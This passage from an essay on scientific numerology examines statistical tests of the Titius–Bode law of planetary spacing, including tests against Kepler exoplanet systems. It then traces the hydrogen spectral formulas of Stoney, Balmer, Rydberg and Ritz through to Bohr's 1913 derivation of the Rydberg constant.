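Statisticians took up the question in 1969, when I. J. Good compared the law with a null model in which planets are scattered at random on a logarithmic scale. In that model, a planet is as likely to be between 1 and 2 units from the Sun as between 10 and 20. Good included the asteroid belt but left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and he guessed that dividing the result by 5 was a fair penalty for the omissions. According to Hayes and Tremaine, he found the observed distances 300 to 700 times as probable if the law was real as if it was not.

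The penalty looks lenient, since there are 84 ways to choose three planets out of nine. But not all those choices are equally natural, and it is easier to justify leaving out a planet at either end of the system than one in the middle.

In 1971 Bradley Efron objected to the null model in Good's analysis. From Venus outwards, each gap between neighbouring planets is wider than the one before, until the gap between Neptune and Pluto. Efron therefore compared the law with random systems whose gaps also widen outwards. He repeated the rest of the analysis, and the ratio in favour of the law fell to 8 to 5. In 1988 Conway and Zelenka left out only Pluto, used a more realistic penalty, and got a ratio of about 1.

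Good and Efron used the same law and the same distances, and reached different answers because they disagreed about what the planets would look like without the law. In Hayes and Tremaine's simulations, only 0.4 percent of systems of nine randomly scattered planets have gaps that widen all the way out. Under Good's null model, then, a system with widening gaps is already unusual, whether or not it follows the law closely. Under Efron's model every system has them. Restricting the random systems to that 0.4 percent makes each of them 250 times as probable, so the evidence against chance shrinks by the same factor. (The factor is smaller for the seven bodies that Good used.)

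Both null models have problems. Good's allows two planets to orbit so close together that their gravity would soon disrupt their orbits. Efron chose widening gaps because the law predicts them, which comes close to building the law into the null model. Hayes and Tremaine object that Efron's condition has no physical basis, since it ignores the planets' masses. A better null model would use what physicists know about planets independently of the law.

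Efron was also sceptical of the whole exercise, writing that fitting a curve with three constants to ten points, with three exceptions, "brings one to the far edge of the known world". The column *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition* describes an informal check from 2003, in which its author and Jim Zidek asked whether short sequences of numbers usually fit a formula of Bode's type when the constants can be adjusted. Some sequences without erratic jumps fitted very well.

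### Random systems that could survive

Lecar, in *Bode's Law*, had suggested in 1973 that random numbers would produce a nearly constant spacing ratio if no two planets could be too close together. Hayes and Tremaine tested this idea on a large scale. They measured closeness in Hill radii. A planet's Hill radius is roughly the distance within which its own gravity, and not the Sun's, controls the motion of a small body. For a planet of mass M at distance r from the Sun, it is

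h = r × (M/3M☉)^(1/3)

where M☉ is the Sun's mass. The Earth's Hill radius is about 1 percent of its distance from the Sun, and Jupiter's is about 7 percent.

Hayes and Tremaine generated 4,096 random planetary systems for each of nine spacing rules. For each system, they drew nine orbital distances between 0.2 and 50 times the Earth's, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and sorted them. For most of the rules, they gave the planets the masses of the real ones, from Mercury to Pluto. A typical rule required the distance between neighbouring planets to be at least k times the sum of their Hill radii. If any pair was too close, they discarded all nine distances and drew again.

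| Minimum spacing | Lists drawn per accepted system | Accepted systems with widening gaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.4% |
| k = 1 | 1.92 | 0.8% |
| k = 2 | 3.94 | 1.6% |
| k = 1, all planets as heavy as Jupiter | 7.88 | 1.9% |
| k = 4 | 19.3 | 4.5% |
| k = 1, with allowance for oval orbits | 44.1 | 3.4% |
| Outer period at least 3/2 of the inner | 230 | 10.5% |
| Both of the previous two rules | 479 | 9.7% |
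| k = 8 | 2,820 | 11.7% |

They fitted each system with a general form of the law,

r = a + bcⁱ

where i numbers the planets from 0 to 8, and a, b and c are constants that the computer adjusts to make the proportional errors as small as possible. (Here a is one of the constants and r is the distance.)

They also made the same exceptions for the random systems that people had made for the Solar System. Each fit could leave out up to three planets and include one empty place, like the one between Mars and Jupiter, in the system's widest gap. There are 130 ways to leave out up to three of nine planets. Trying each with and without an empty place makes 260 fits per system, or about 9.6 million for the whole experiment. They kept the best fit for each number of omitted planets, with and without the empty place.

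Without an empty place, between 15 and 70 percent of the random systems fitted better than the Solar System, depending on the spacing rule and the number of planets ignored. With an empty place, the Solar System did better, but at least about 4 percent of random systems still fitted better. Stricter spacing rules generally made its fit less unusual. When Hayes and Tremaine counted the asteroid belt as a planet and ignored no planets, the Solar System fitted better than 90 to 98 percent of the random systems.

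Its best result came with an empty place between Mars and Jupiter and with Mercury, Neptune and Pluto ignored. The fitted formula was 0.450 + 0.132 × 2.032ⁱ, close to the original rule (0.4 + 0.15 × 2ⁱ, with i = 1 for Venus). The sum of squared errors was 10 to 30 times smaller than the average for random systems with the same number of exceptions.

Hayes and Tremaine think this comparison is unfair, even though it looks like strong evidence for the law. Giving every system the same number of exceptions corrects for the fact that exceptions improve any fit, but not for the choice of which kinds to allow. Astronomers settled on one empty place and a few ignored planets because those exceptions made the law fit the Solar System. In another system, they might have split the planets into two groups and given each its own formula, and the Solar System might then have fit poorly. Even counting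 the asteroid belt as a planet is partly a choice made to suit the law.

The ratio of 2 is not significant either. Nine planets spread from 0.2 to 50 have eight gaps, so their average ratio is the eighth root of 250, which is 1.99. This is why the random systems' fitted ratios clustered near 2 under the strict spacing rules, and Hayes and Tremaine warn against reading much into it.

### How minimum spacing produces a regular series

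A spacing limit leads to regular spacing because a planet's Hill radius grows in proportion to its distance from the Sun. Suppose that each planet keeps its neighbours out of a zone that extends a fraction V of its distance on either side. The zone around planet i then ends at rᵢ(1 + V), and the zone around the next planet begins at rᵢ₊₁(1 − V). If the planets are packed as tightly as possible, the zones just touch:

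rᵢ(1 + V) = rᵢ₊₁(1 − V)

so that

rᵢ₊₁/rᵢ = (1 + V)/(1 − V)

The right-hand side is the same for every pair, so each planet's distance is a fixed multiple of the previous one's, and the distances form a geometric series. If V is one third, for example, each planet is twice as far out as the one before.

Real planets have different masses, so V varies, and they are not packed as tightly as possible. Both make the spacing less regular, but not fully random. Ruling out close pairs also makes very wide gaps rarer, because the same number of planets has to fit into the same range.

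Hayes and Tremaine's spacing limits were probably too weak. Two small planets can stay in stable orbits when k is between 2 and 4, but larger groups need more room. Research they cite suggests that no spacing keeps such a group stable forever, and that lasting a billion years takes a k of about 13 or more. The outer planets have a spacing of more than 15 on the same scale. The strictest rule they tried, k = 8, already required discarding thousands of lists for each one they kept. They conjecture that if they simulated the planets' motions for billions of years and discarded the systems that fell apart, the remaining systems would fit the law even better. They concluded that the law's only significance is that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced.

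They also tested their assumption about where planets start. Scattering the planets evenly by the square root of distance, which roughly matches the expected spread of material around the young Sun, changed the results only slightly. The choice of starting distribution mattered less as the spacing limits became stricter.

Lynch (2003), in *On the Significance of the Titius-Bode Law*, used a similar method but drew a more cautious conclusion. Lynch found that the probability of getting the observed pattern by chance is sensitive to the restrictions placed on the random orbits, and argued that such tests cannot settle whether laws of this type are significant. Krommydas and Scardigli cite this as an argument that the agreement cannot safely be attributed to chance, but Lynch also denied that chance could be ruled out.

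### Planets of other stars

Until the 1990s astronomers knew of no other planetary system like ours, so they could not test the law on one. NASA's Kepler space telescope later made such tests possible by finding many stars with four or more planets. It detected a planet by the slight dimming of a star when the planet passed in front of it.

Bovaird and Lineweaver tested a simpler version of the law on 68 such systems:

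Pₙ = P₀ × αⁿ

Here Pₙ is the period of planet n, and P₀ and α are constants fitted separately to each system. By Kepler's third law, a fixed ratio between successive periods means a fixed ratio between successive distances. This version drops Titius's 0.4 and does not predict what the ratio should be.

Bovaird and Lineweaver first looked at 31 systems, or parts of systems, that seemed to have no room for more planets, and found that 29 of them fitted about as well as the Solar System or better. This is good evidence that planets in crowded systems are regularly spaced, but it does not show that systems with room to spare are equally regular. Minimum spacing should have its strongest effect in crowded systems, and they themselves think the pattern arises because planets clear out their surroundings.

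They made that further assumption to predict new planets. If a system fitted worse than the Solar System, they supposed that some of its planets were still undetected. They added hypothetical planets to the gaps and chose the arrangement that improved the fit most per added planet. An added planet sits exactly on the fitted line, so it contributes no error. They also predicted one more planet beyond the outermost known one in each system. This gave 141 predictions, 73 in the gaps and 68 beyond the outermost known planets.

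Bovaird and Lineweaver tested the method on the Solar System by removing known bodies. When they removed Uranus and the asteroid belt, the method restored both. But when they tried every possible pair, it recovered the complete system only 38 percent of the time, and with three bodies missing it did so 29 percent of the time.

Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched three and a half years of Kepler data for 97 of the predicted planets, in 56 systems. They found five. They had expected about 15, after allowing for planets that are too small to detect or never pass in front of their star. Of the planets predicted between known ones, they expected to find about 11, with a low estimate of 9, and found three. Of those predicted beyond the outermost known planet, they expected about four and found two. Under a different assumption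 about the sizes of small planets, the shortfall in outer planets was no longer surprising, but the shortfall in planets between known ones still was.

The most direct test of the idea that poor fits mean missing planets came from eight crowded systems that did not fit the law well. Bovaird and Lineweaver had predicted 20 new planets in those systems. Huang and Bakos expected to see about four of them and found none.

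In the law's favor, five of the six new planets that Huang and Bakos found were near predicted periods. But they had searched more carefully at those periods, inspecting even weak signals there by eye, and the predicted ranges were wide. In the system KOI-1952, for example, Bovaird and Lineweaver predicted planets with periods of 13 ± 2 and 19 ± 2 days, between known planets at 8.0 and 27.7 days. Those two ranges cover 42 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Huang and Bakos found a planet at 13.3 days, which counts as a success but would not have been very surprising without the law.

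The sixth planet was in KOI-733, whose four previously known planets fitted the law much better than the Solar System's do. The new planet has a period of 15.1 days and lies between planets with periods of 11.3 and 18.6 days, where the law predicted no planet. Including it raised the measure of error from 0.22 to 4.06, compared with about 1 for the Solar System.

Huang and Bakos also tested the predictions in a way that did not depend on finding any planets. If the predicted planets are real, adding them to the poorly fitting systems should produce the same mix of period ratios as in the systems that already fit. Instead, the completed systems had too many neighbouring planets with period ratios near 3 to 2 and too few near 2 to 1. Two samples from the same population would differ that much by chance about three times in 100 billion.

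Bovaird and Lineweaver replied in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* (2014). They estimated how each system is tilted towards the Earth and kept only the predicted planets likely to pass in front of their stars. Based on the planets already found, they calculated that this would roughly triple the detection rate. This is a sensible way to plan a search, but it does little to answer the criticism, because Huang and Bakos had already allowed for planets that never cross their stars. The new study also included 77 systems with only three known planets, each of which had to already fit the law better than the Solar System does.

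### A null model without stability

Krommydas and Scardigli revisit the question using 32 single-star systems, including our own, with at least five known planets each. For each system, they plot the logarithm of each planet's orbital period against its order from the star and fit a straight line. They measure the fit by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit. The average R² is 0.966, and 25 of the 32 systems reach 0.95, which they call optimal agreement.

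For comparison, they generated 4,000 artificial systems of five to eight planets, whose average R² was 0.905. They conclude that chance is "reasonably excluded" as the origin of the rule and that it is now an established empirical law, perhaps a little like Balmer's formula for the hydrogen spectrum.

Krommydas and Scardigli's null model does not include stability. In what they call a "first naive attempt", they drew the artificial periods at random between 0 and 1 and sorted them, with no limit on how close two planets could be. The result shows that real planets are more regularly spaced than random numbers, which Hayes and Tremaine had also found for the Solar System when they set no minimum spacing. It does not show that real planets are more regularly spaced than random planets that could survive together, which a law beyond stability would require. Krommydas and Scardigli discuss Hayes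 and Tremaine's experiment but do not repeat it for the 31 other stars. They take its result as support for their view, since it suggests that a physical process lies behind the rule. This is partly fair, but the process it suggests is the removal of planets that are too close together, which would produce regular spacing without any further law.

An R² of 0.95 is easier to reach than it sounds. Any list of numbers sorted into increasing order lies fairly close to a rising line, so even random systems average 0.905. The star KOI-351, also called Kepler-90, has eight planets and an R² of 0.963, which counts as optimal agreement. Yet the ratios between the periods of neighbouring planets range from 1.24 to 4.13, although the rule requires them all to be equal.

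Krommydas and Scardigli suggest that a planet is missing from each of the seven systems with an R² below 0.95. Adding one to Kepler-186, between the fourth and fifth planets, raises its R² from 0.927 to 0.988. They acknowledge that moving one group of points away from another generally raises R², and they add only one planet per system. Their approach is more restrained than the 141 predictions of 2013, and it gives specific periods to check, such as 56 days for Kepler-186. So far, though, the better fits depend on planets that nobody has detected.

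They also expected older systems to fit better, because those systems had had more time to settle, but found no such trend. A minimum spacing between planets does not require a trend with age. Bovaird and Lineweaver cite simulations in which planets closer than about 10 Hill radii were likely to disrupt one another within 100 million years. The youngest star in the sample is about 500 million years old, so even its system has had time for such disruption.

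### Regular spacing without the formula

The spacing of the planets is roughly regular. From Mercury to Neptune, with Ceres included, each body is between 1.4 and 2.0 times as far from the Sun as the one before. Planets around many other stars have similarly regular spacing, and gravity is a plausible reason for it. Neither the regularity nor this explanation supports the specific formula 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ.

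Good came to a similar view in *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, which lists the law among hypotheses that are probably wrong but might suggest something better. His other example is William Prout's 1815 proposal that the weights of all atoms are whole multiples of hydrogen's. In a 1960 table of 49 atomic weights, 27 are within 0.1 of a whole number, compared with about 10 expected by chance. The proposal is false, but physicists later found that many weights are close to whole numbers because atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons of almost equal mass.

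The comparison with Prout makes the Titius–Bode law look better than it is, because Prout's numbers were right to within a small correction. Planetary systems may not share any one formula, even approximately. In a model of planet formation that Jacques Laskar published in 2000, small bodies merge whenever they come too close, until the remaining orbits are stable. The final spacing depends on how the material was distributed at the start. If its density falls off as the 3/2 power of distance, the planets' distances form a geometric series, as in the modern versions of the law. If the density is the same everywhere, the distance of the nth planet grows roughly as n² instead.

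## Formulas for the hydrogen lines, 1871 to 1908

The Titius–Bode law was off by 3 to 5 percent for several of the planets known in 1766. Formulas for the hydrogen lines could be tested much more strictly, because spectroscopists could measure wavelengths to about one part in 40,000.

A gas that is heated or carries an electric discharge gives off light only at certain wavelengths. A spectroscope spreads the light out by wavelength, and each wavelength appears on a photographic plate as a narrow line. Thomsen (2008), in *The Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, credits Kirchhoff and Bunsen with establishing in 1860 that each element has its own set of lines. In 1868 Anders Ångström published precise wavelengths for the lines in sunlight, in units of a ten-millionth of a millimetre, now called angstroms (Å). Hydrogen has four prominent lines in the visible range. The last column of the table gives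 their frequencies, which are inversely proportional to the wavelengths, scaled so that the red line is 20.

| Line | Colour | Wavelength (Å) | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hα | Red | 6562.10 | 20 |
| Hβ | Blue-green | 4860.74 | 27.0004 |
| Hγ | Blue | 4340.10 | 30.2394 |
| Hδ | Violet | 4101.20 | 32.0009 |

### Stoney's harmonics

George Johnstone Stoney noticed in 1871 that three of these frequencies are in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. A violin string vibrates at a lowest frequency and at whole-number multiples of it, called harmonics. Stoney concluded that something in the hydrogen molecule vibrates in the same way, and that the three lines are its 20th, 27th and 32nd harmonics.

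*A path to Balmer's formula* (Redžić, 2024) gives Stoney's calculated wavelength for the fundamental as 131,277.14 Å. Dividing it by 20, 27 and 32 reproduces the three wavelengths, corrected for the refraction of air, to within 0.08 Å, or about one part in 90,000 at worst.

The match is too close to be luck. If four lines fell at random, the chance that three of them would match harmonics this well, with the lowest no higher than the 20th, is about 1 in 25,000. But if hydrogen vibrated like a string, ten other harmonics, the 21st to the 26th and the 28th to the 31st, would lie between the red line and the violet one, and hydrogen shows none of them. It does have a line, Hγ, at 30.24 times the fundamental frequency, where a string would have none. Stoney could not fit Hγ into the scheme, and he gave up this research.

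If molecules do vibrate like strings, other elements should have simple ratios too. Many of them have far more lines than hydrogen, so some simple ratios will appear by chance. A spectrum of 100 lines contains 4,950 pairs. With ratios of whole numbers up to 32 and a tolerance of one part in 50,000, about 50 of those pairs would match even if the lines fell at random. In an 1881 paper for the Royal Society, Arthur Schuster counted the simple ratios in the spectra of other elements, compared the count with what chance would give, and found no excess. His chance calculation was a null model in the sense used earlier, nearly ninety years before Good applied one to the planets.

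Schuster's result was strong evidence against harmonics as a general law of spectra. It left the ratio in hydrogen unexplained, since chance was a poor explanation for it and the analogy with a vibrating string now was too.

### Balmer's formula

Johann Jakob Balmer taught mathematics at a girls' school in Basel. According to the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers' *Balmer, Johann Jakob* (2007), he was 60 when he published his formula, and he offered no physical explanation for it. He too had noticed the simple ratios, either independently or from Stoney's work. But Redžić quotes him as saying that the analogy with sound did not lead to "a clearer insight". He looked instead for one number that would give all four wavelengths when multiplied by simple fractions.

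In Balmer's *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), that number is 3645.6 Å and the fractions are 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. They look irregular until one multiplies the top and bottom of the second and fourth by 4, which gives

9/5, 16/12, 25/21, 36/32

The numerators are now the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each denominator is 4 less than its numerator. The formula is therefore

λ = h × m²/(m² − 4)

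where λ is the wavelength, h is 3645.6 Å and m is 3, 4, 5 or 6.

Balmer never said how he arrived at his formula. Redžić shows that the data alone do not determine the fractions he used. The set 3/5, 4/9, 25/63 and 3/8 fits equally well with a constant three times as large, but it has no visible pattern. Balmer was free to choose a set that had one, which makes the formula's close fit somewhat less impressive.

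The formula still fit remarkably well, missing Ångström's wavelengths by at most one part in 40,000, which Balmer thought was probably within the error of measurement. But four lines are little evidence for a formula. Once one line has fixed h, stating the other three to this accuracy takes about 40 bits, and stating the formula takes nearly as many in the code used for the planets. The formula would save many bits only if it also held for lines Balmer had not used.

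Balmer then used the formula to calculate the next line, with m = 7, and got 3969.65 Å. This is at the violet end of the visible range and very close to a calcium line that Ångström had measured at 3968.1 Å. Balmer knew of no hydrogen line there, and supposed that either the temperature had been wrong for producing it or the formula did not hold generally. When he told Eduard Hagenbach, the colleague who had encouraged him to work on the problem, he learned that astronomers had already measured this line and several more. Hermann Vogel had measured hydrogen lines in the violet and ultraviolet, and William Huggins had found lines at nearly the same wavelengths in the light of white stars. Hagenbach himself compared these lines with the formula.

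| m | Formula (Å) | Measured (Å) | Difference | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | +0.02 | Ångström |
| 4 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 | −0.06 | Ångström |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 | +0.1 | Ångström |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 | −0.1 | Ångström |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | −0.7 | Vogel |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887.5 | −1.1 | Huggins |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | −1.0 | Huggins |
| 10 | 3797.5 | 3795 | −2.5 | Huggins |
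| 11 | 3770.24 | 3767.5 | −2.7 | Huggins |

The last five lines are the best test of the formula because Balmer had fixed both it and its constant before he heard of them. The formula's lines are closer together in the ultraviolet, so a chance match is more likely there. A line placed at random near 3770 Å would have about a 23 percent chance of falling as close to one of the formula's lines as Huggins's did, while the chance of matching as closely as Vogel's line near 3970 Å is about 1 percent. The chance that all five would match this closely at random is less than one in a million, compared with 1 in 85 for the Titius–Bode law's successes with Uranus and Ceres.

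The differences for those five lines are all negative, and they grow. Balmer attributed them to disagreement between observers' scales. Measurements of the red line alone ranged from 6559.5 to 6565.6 Å, and lowering h slightly brought the formula closer to Vogel's and Huggins's figures. His explanation was plausible, but a formula that gradually became less accurate along the series would have produced much the same differences. Balmer recognised this. He listed the wavelengths the formula gave up to m = 17 and wrote that only observation could show whether the lines would follow it that far or whether "other numerical relations gradually replace it".

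Schuster's *On a New Law Connecting the Periods of Molecular Vibrations* (1896) states that Balmer's formula represents all the hydrogen lines then known, up to m = 15. Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, reports that by 1913 astronomers had found 33 lines of the series in the spectra of stars, far more than anyone had produced in a laboratory.

The lines known only from stars are weaker evidence than the others. Spectroscopists often identified a stellar line as hydrogen's because it fell on the hydrogen curve, so the line could not fully count as a test of that curve. This practice led to at least one error, in which they attributed helium lines to hydrogen. Vogel's measurements therefore matter because they covered the same five lines as the table above without depending on stars.

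Balmer also could not find any connection between his formula and hydrogen's second spectrum, which has a great many lines. He did not know whether other elements had fundamental numbers like 3645.6, and he expected that finding them would take extremely exact measurements. He suggested that if other elements had no such numbers, the hydrogen formula might be a special case of a more general one.

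### Why three lines looked like harmonics

Stoney's ratio follows from Balmer's formula. Since frequency is proportional to 1/λ, turning the formula upside down gives

1/λ = (4/h) × (1/4 − 1/m²)

For the four visible lines, the part in brackets is

- Hα: 1/4 − 1/9 = 5/36
- Hβ: 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16
- Hγ: 1/4 − 1/25 = 21/100
- Hδ: 1/4 − 1/36 = 2/9

Multiplying each by 144 gives 20, 27, 30.24 and 32. The numbers 20, 27 and 32 are exactly Stoney's, and 30.24 corresponds to the line he had to leave out.

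144 times the bracket is 36 − 144/m², which is a whole number only when m² divides 144, as it does for m = 3, 4, 6 and 12. The first three values happen to belong to visible lines, and the fourth belongs to an ultraviolet line at 3750 Å, which would have been Stoney's 35th harmonic. All the other lines fall between whole numbers.

Stoney's ratio was exact, but his interpretation of it was wrong. A test against chance would have correctly supported the ratio, but it could not have shown whether a vibrating string was the cause. The missing line, Hγ, could have shown that. Including it as a harmonic would have required a fundamental 25 times slower, which would have made the visible lines the 500th, 675th, 756th and 800th harmonics. The line at m = 7 would then have required a fundamental 49 times slower again. Balmer's formula covers both lines without any change.

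The two accounts also differ at high frequencies. The harmonics of an ideal string go up in equal steps without end, but on Stoney's scale hydrogen's lines get closer together as they approach a limit of 36. That limit corresponds to a wavelength of 3645.6 Å, which is Balmer's constant.

### One constant for many elements

The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg was already looking for patterns in other spectra when he learned of Balmer's work. He used wave numbers, the number of waves in a centimetre, which are proportional to frequency. In Rydberg's *On the Structure of the Line-Spectra of the Chemical Elements* (1890), the lines of an element fall into several series, each approximately following

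n = n₀ − N₀/(m + μ)²

Here n is the wave number of a line and m is a positive integer. The constants n₀ and μ differ from one series to another, and n₀ is the limit of the series. N₀ is 109,721.6 for every series of every element.

Balmer's formula has this form with μ = 0 and m starting at 3, so he had been right to suspect that hydrogen was a special case. When his formula is inverted, the factor 4/h is 109,721.3 with h in centimetres, which matches Rydberg's constant to within Rydberg's rounding.

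For one of lithium's series, Rydberg set n₀ to 43,487.7 and μ to 0.9596. The formula then gave nine lines between 6705 and 2359 Å with errors of at most 2.2 Å, most of them under 1 Å. Fitting two constants to nine lines leaves seven to check the formula. The fit is still far looser than Balmer's, with errors of up to about one part in 1,500, and Rydberg presented the formula as an approximation.

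Rydberg could choose n₀ and μ to suit each series, but he had to use the same N₀ for all of them, which makes the shared constant more impressive than any single fit. Kepler's third law has the same exponent for the planets and for Jupiter's moons, but its constant depends on the central body. In Rydberg's formula, even the constant was the same from one element to another. That suggested a common cause in all atoms, though the formula did not identify it.

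Rydberg also made a prediction for gallium, which had only two measured lines. He had found that his constants vary regularly through the periodic table, so he estimated gallium's by interpolating between those of neighbouring elements. His estimates put a pair of lines at about 4174 and 4034 Å, and one set of measurements gave 4171 and 4033 Å. He wrote that the agreement was "even better than could well be expected". Rydberg's test used an element whose spectrum had played no part in choosing the constants, whereas Balmer had tested his formula on further lines of hydrogen, the element he had fitted it to.

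### Adding and subtracting lines

Rydberg also wrote his formula in a symmetrical form, as the difference between two quantities of the same type, each with its own whole number. Fixing one number and varying the other gives one series, and doing the reverse gives another. For hydrogen, this becomes

1/λ = R × (1/n² − 1/m²)

where R is Rydberg's constant, n is fixed for each series, and m is any larger whole number. Balmer's series is the one with n = 2.

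Balmer had tried to generalise his formula too, and he had chosen a different form, λ = h × m²/(m² − n²). As Redžić points out, this was a mistake. Rydberg's form is equivalent to λ = (h/4) × m²n²/(m² − n²). When n is 2, the extra factor n²/4 is 1, so the two versions are identical for every line that Balmer knew. No measurement of those lines, however accurate, could have told him which to prefer. They separate as soon as n changes:

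| n | First line, Balmer's version (Å) | First line, Rydberg's version (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4861 | 1215 |
| 2 | 6562 | 6562 |
| 3 | 8333 | 18,749 |

Balmer noted that nobody had seen the lines his version gave for n = 3 and above, and he supposed they would appear only under quite new conditions of temperature and pressure.

Schuster reached the n = 3 series by another route in 1896. In the alkali metals he found that subtracting the frequency of the lowest line of the principal series, the strongest one, from that series's limit gives the limit of two other series. For lithium, the wave numbers are 43,585 − 14,907 = 28,678, and the limits of the other two series were 28,667 and 28,587. Schuster called it astonishing that this had gone unnoticed so long, though Rydberg's symmetrical formula already implied it. Applied to hydrogen, the rule subtracts Hα from the limit of Balmer's series:

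R/4 − R × (1/4 − 1/9) = R/9

Schuster predicted "with some confidence" that hydrogen has infrared lines that converge at 8206.6 Å. In Rydberg's version of the formula, the n = 3 series converges at 9h/4. With Balmer's value for h, this is 8202.6 Å, only 4 Å below Schuster's figure.

In 1908 the Swiss physicist Walther Ritz turned such subtractions into a general method, which he called the combination principle. Adding or subtracting the frequencies of certain known lines gives the frequencies of others. The reason is visible in the formula. Each line is the difference between two terms, R/n² and R/m², so when two lines share a term, subtracting one line from the other cancels it. For Hβ and Hα the shared term is R/4:

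R × (1/4 − 1/16) − R × (1/4 − 1/9) = R × (1/9 − 1/16)

The calculation also works directly on the measurements, without any formula. Ångström's wavelengths give wave numbers of 20,573.0 for Hβ and 15,239.0 for Hα. The difference is 5334.0, which corresponds to an infrared wavelength of about 18,748 Å. According to Norton, Ritz reported in the same paper that Friedrich Paschen had written to him to say he had observed this line. It is the first line of what physicists now call the Paschen series, and its wavelength differs by more than 10,000 Å from the one Balmer's version would have given.

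Ritz's principle does not specify which pairs of lines to combine, and some of the combinations it allows match no observed line. For hydrogen, the general formula shows which lines share a term, and therefore which pairs to combine. Spectroscopists studying other elements had to determine this by observation.

Theodore Lyman found the n = 1 series in the ultraviolet. Thomsen dates the discovery to 1906, while Norton cites a report that Lyman sent to *Nature* in 1914. The first line of the series is near 1215 Å, as Rydberg's version of the formula predicts. The n = 4 and n = 5 series followed in 1922 and 1924, and the n = 6 series in 1953.

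By 1908 no one seriously thought the regularity was due to chance. Balmer had fitted his formula to four lines, but it also matched lines in the ultraviolet and, once Rydberg had corrected its general form, in the infrared. Its constant, R, appeared in the spectra of many other elements. *Early Atomic Models* (2012) notes that the formula still had no theoretical explanation. Rydberg and Schuster both wrote of vibrations, as Stoney had, but no one knew of a vibrating body whose frequencies were differences between terms of the form R/n², and no one could calculate R from other known quantities.

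## Bohr's and Sommerfeld's derivations, 1913 to 1928

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr derived the general formula for hydrogen's lines from a model of the atom, and calculated its constant R from quantities others had measured for other purposes. Three years later Arnold Sommerfeld, in Munich, extended the model and derived a formula for much finer details of the spectrum. The electron orbits in his derivation do not exist, but in 1928 physicists derived the same formula from a far better theory.

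### Calculating R

Ernest Rutherford had concluded in 1911 that an atom has a tiny, heavy, positively charged nucleus with electrons around it. Hydrogen would then be one electron circling one nucleus. But by the ordinary laws of electricity, a circling electron gives off light and so loses energy. It should spiral into the nucleus, circling faster and faster, and its light should cover a continuous range of frequencies instead of forming lines.

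Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, assumed that the electron can stay in certain orbits without emitting light. It emits light only when it drops from one of these orbits to a smaller one, and the energy it loses equals hν, where ν is the frequency of the light. The constant h comes from Max Planck's theory of the light given off by hot bodies. To pick out the allowed orbits, Bohr required the electron's angular momentum (its mass times its speed times the radius of its orbit) to equal nh/2π, where n is a whole number.

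The rest is algebra. Let m be the electron's mass, e its charge, v its speed and a the radius of its orbit. The electrical attraction holds the electron in its circle, so

mv²/a = e²/a²

and the condition on angular momentum is

mva = nh/2π

Solving the second equation for v and substituting in the first gives the radius:

a = n²h²/(4π²me²)

The energy W needed to pull the electron right out of the atom is e²/a, minus the ½mv² that it already has as energy of motion. By the first equation ½mv² is e²/2a, so

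W = e²/2a = 2π²me⁴/(n²h²)

An electron that drops from orbit n₂ to orbit n₁ gives up the difference between the two values of W:

hν = (2π²me⁴/h²) × (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²)

Dividing by h, and using ν = c/λ, where c is the speed of light, gives

1/λ = R × (1/n₁² − 1/n₂²), with R = 2π²me⁴/(h³c)

This is Rydberg's general form of Balmer's formula. Ritz's subtractions work because each term is the energy of one orbit, divided by hc.

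Bohr compared values of Rc, the constant for frequencies. The spectrum gives 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second, and his formula gave 3.1 × 10¹⁵, about 6 percent too low. He put the difference down to errors in the measured values of e, m and h, which was reasonable. Physicists knew m only through the ratio e/m, so e really enters the formula five times over, and an error of 1 percent in e changes the result by 5 percent. With modern values the formula gives 3.290 × 10¹⁵. (This is no longer an independent check, because physicists now calculate the electron's mass from the formula.)

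An error of 6 percent is slightly worse than the Titius–Bode law's error for Mars. The form of the formula is also weak evidence for Bohr's theory, since he knew Balmer's formula and chose his condition on the orbits to reproduce it. But he could not choose the size of R. In a second derivation in the same paper, he wrote the condition as W = k × nhω, where ω is the number of times the electron goes round per second and k is an unknown constant. This gives Balmer's formula for any value of k. But in very large orbits, where the electron moves slowly, experiments agreed with ordinary electrodynamics, which implies that the light should have the same frequency as the electron's motion. That happens only if k = ½, which is equivalent to the condition on angular momentum. With this value, an electron dropping from orbit 100 to orbit 99, for example, emits light whose frequency differs by about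 1.5 percent from the electron's orbital frequency in either orbit.

For hydrogen's visible lines, the frequency of the light is quite different from the frequency at which the electron orbits. The electron emits the red line when it drops from orbit 3 to orbit 2, and the line's frequency is 1.9 times the electron's orbital frequency in orbit 3 and 0.56 times its orbital frequency in orbit 2. Nothing in Bohr's atom vibrates at the line's frequency, whereas earlier spectroscopists had supposed that something in the atom did.

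The model also explained things that Bohr had not built into it. It gave the hydrogen atom a diameter of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ cm, which is of the right order of magnitude. It suggested that R appears in the spectra of other elements because an electron far outside the rest of a neutral atom is attracted by a net charge of e, as in hydrogen. It explained why nobody had produced more than 12 of the 33 known Balmer lines from a tube of gas. The diameter of an orbit grows as n², so the highest lines need atoms about a thousand times wider than normal, and these have room to exist only in extremely thin gas. Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, adds that radio astronomers have since detected hydrogen atoms in space with n as high as 350.

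Many physicists still disliked the assumptions. Kragh (2010), in *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)*, quotes Rutherford's complaint that the electron would have to know beforehand where it was going to stop. James Jeans, who found the theory convincing, said the only justification so far for its assumptions was "the very weighty one of success".

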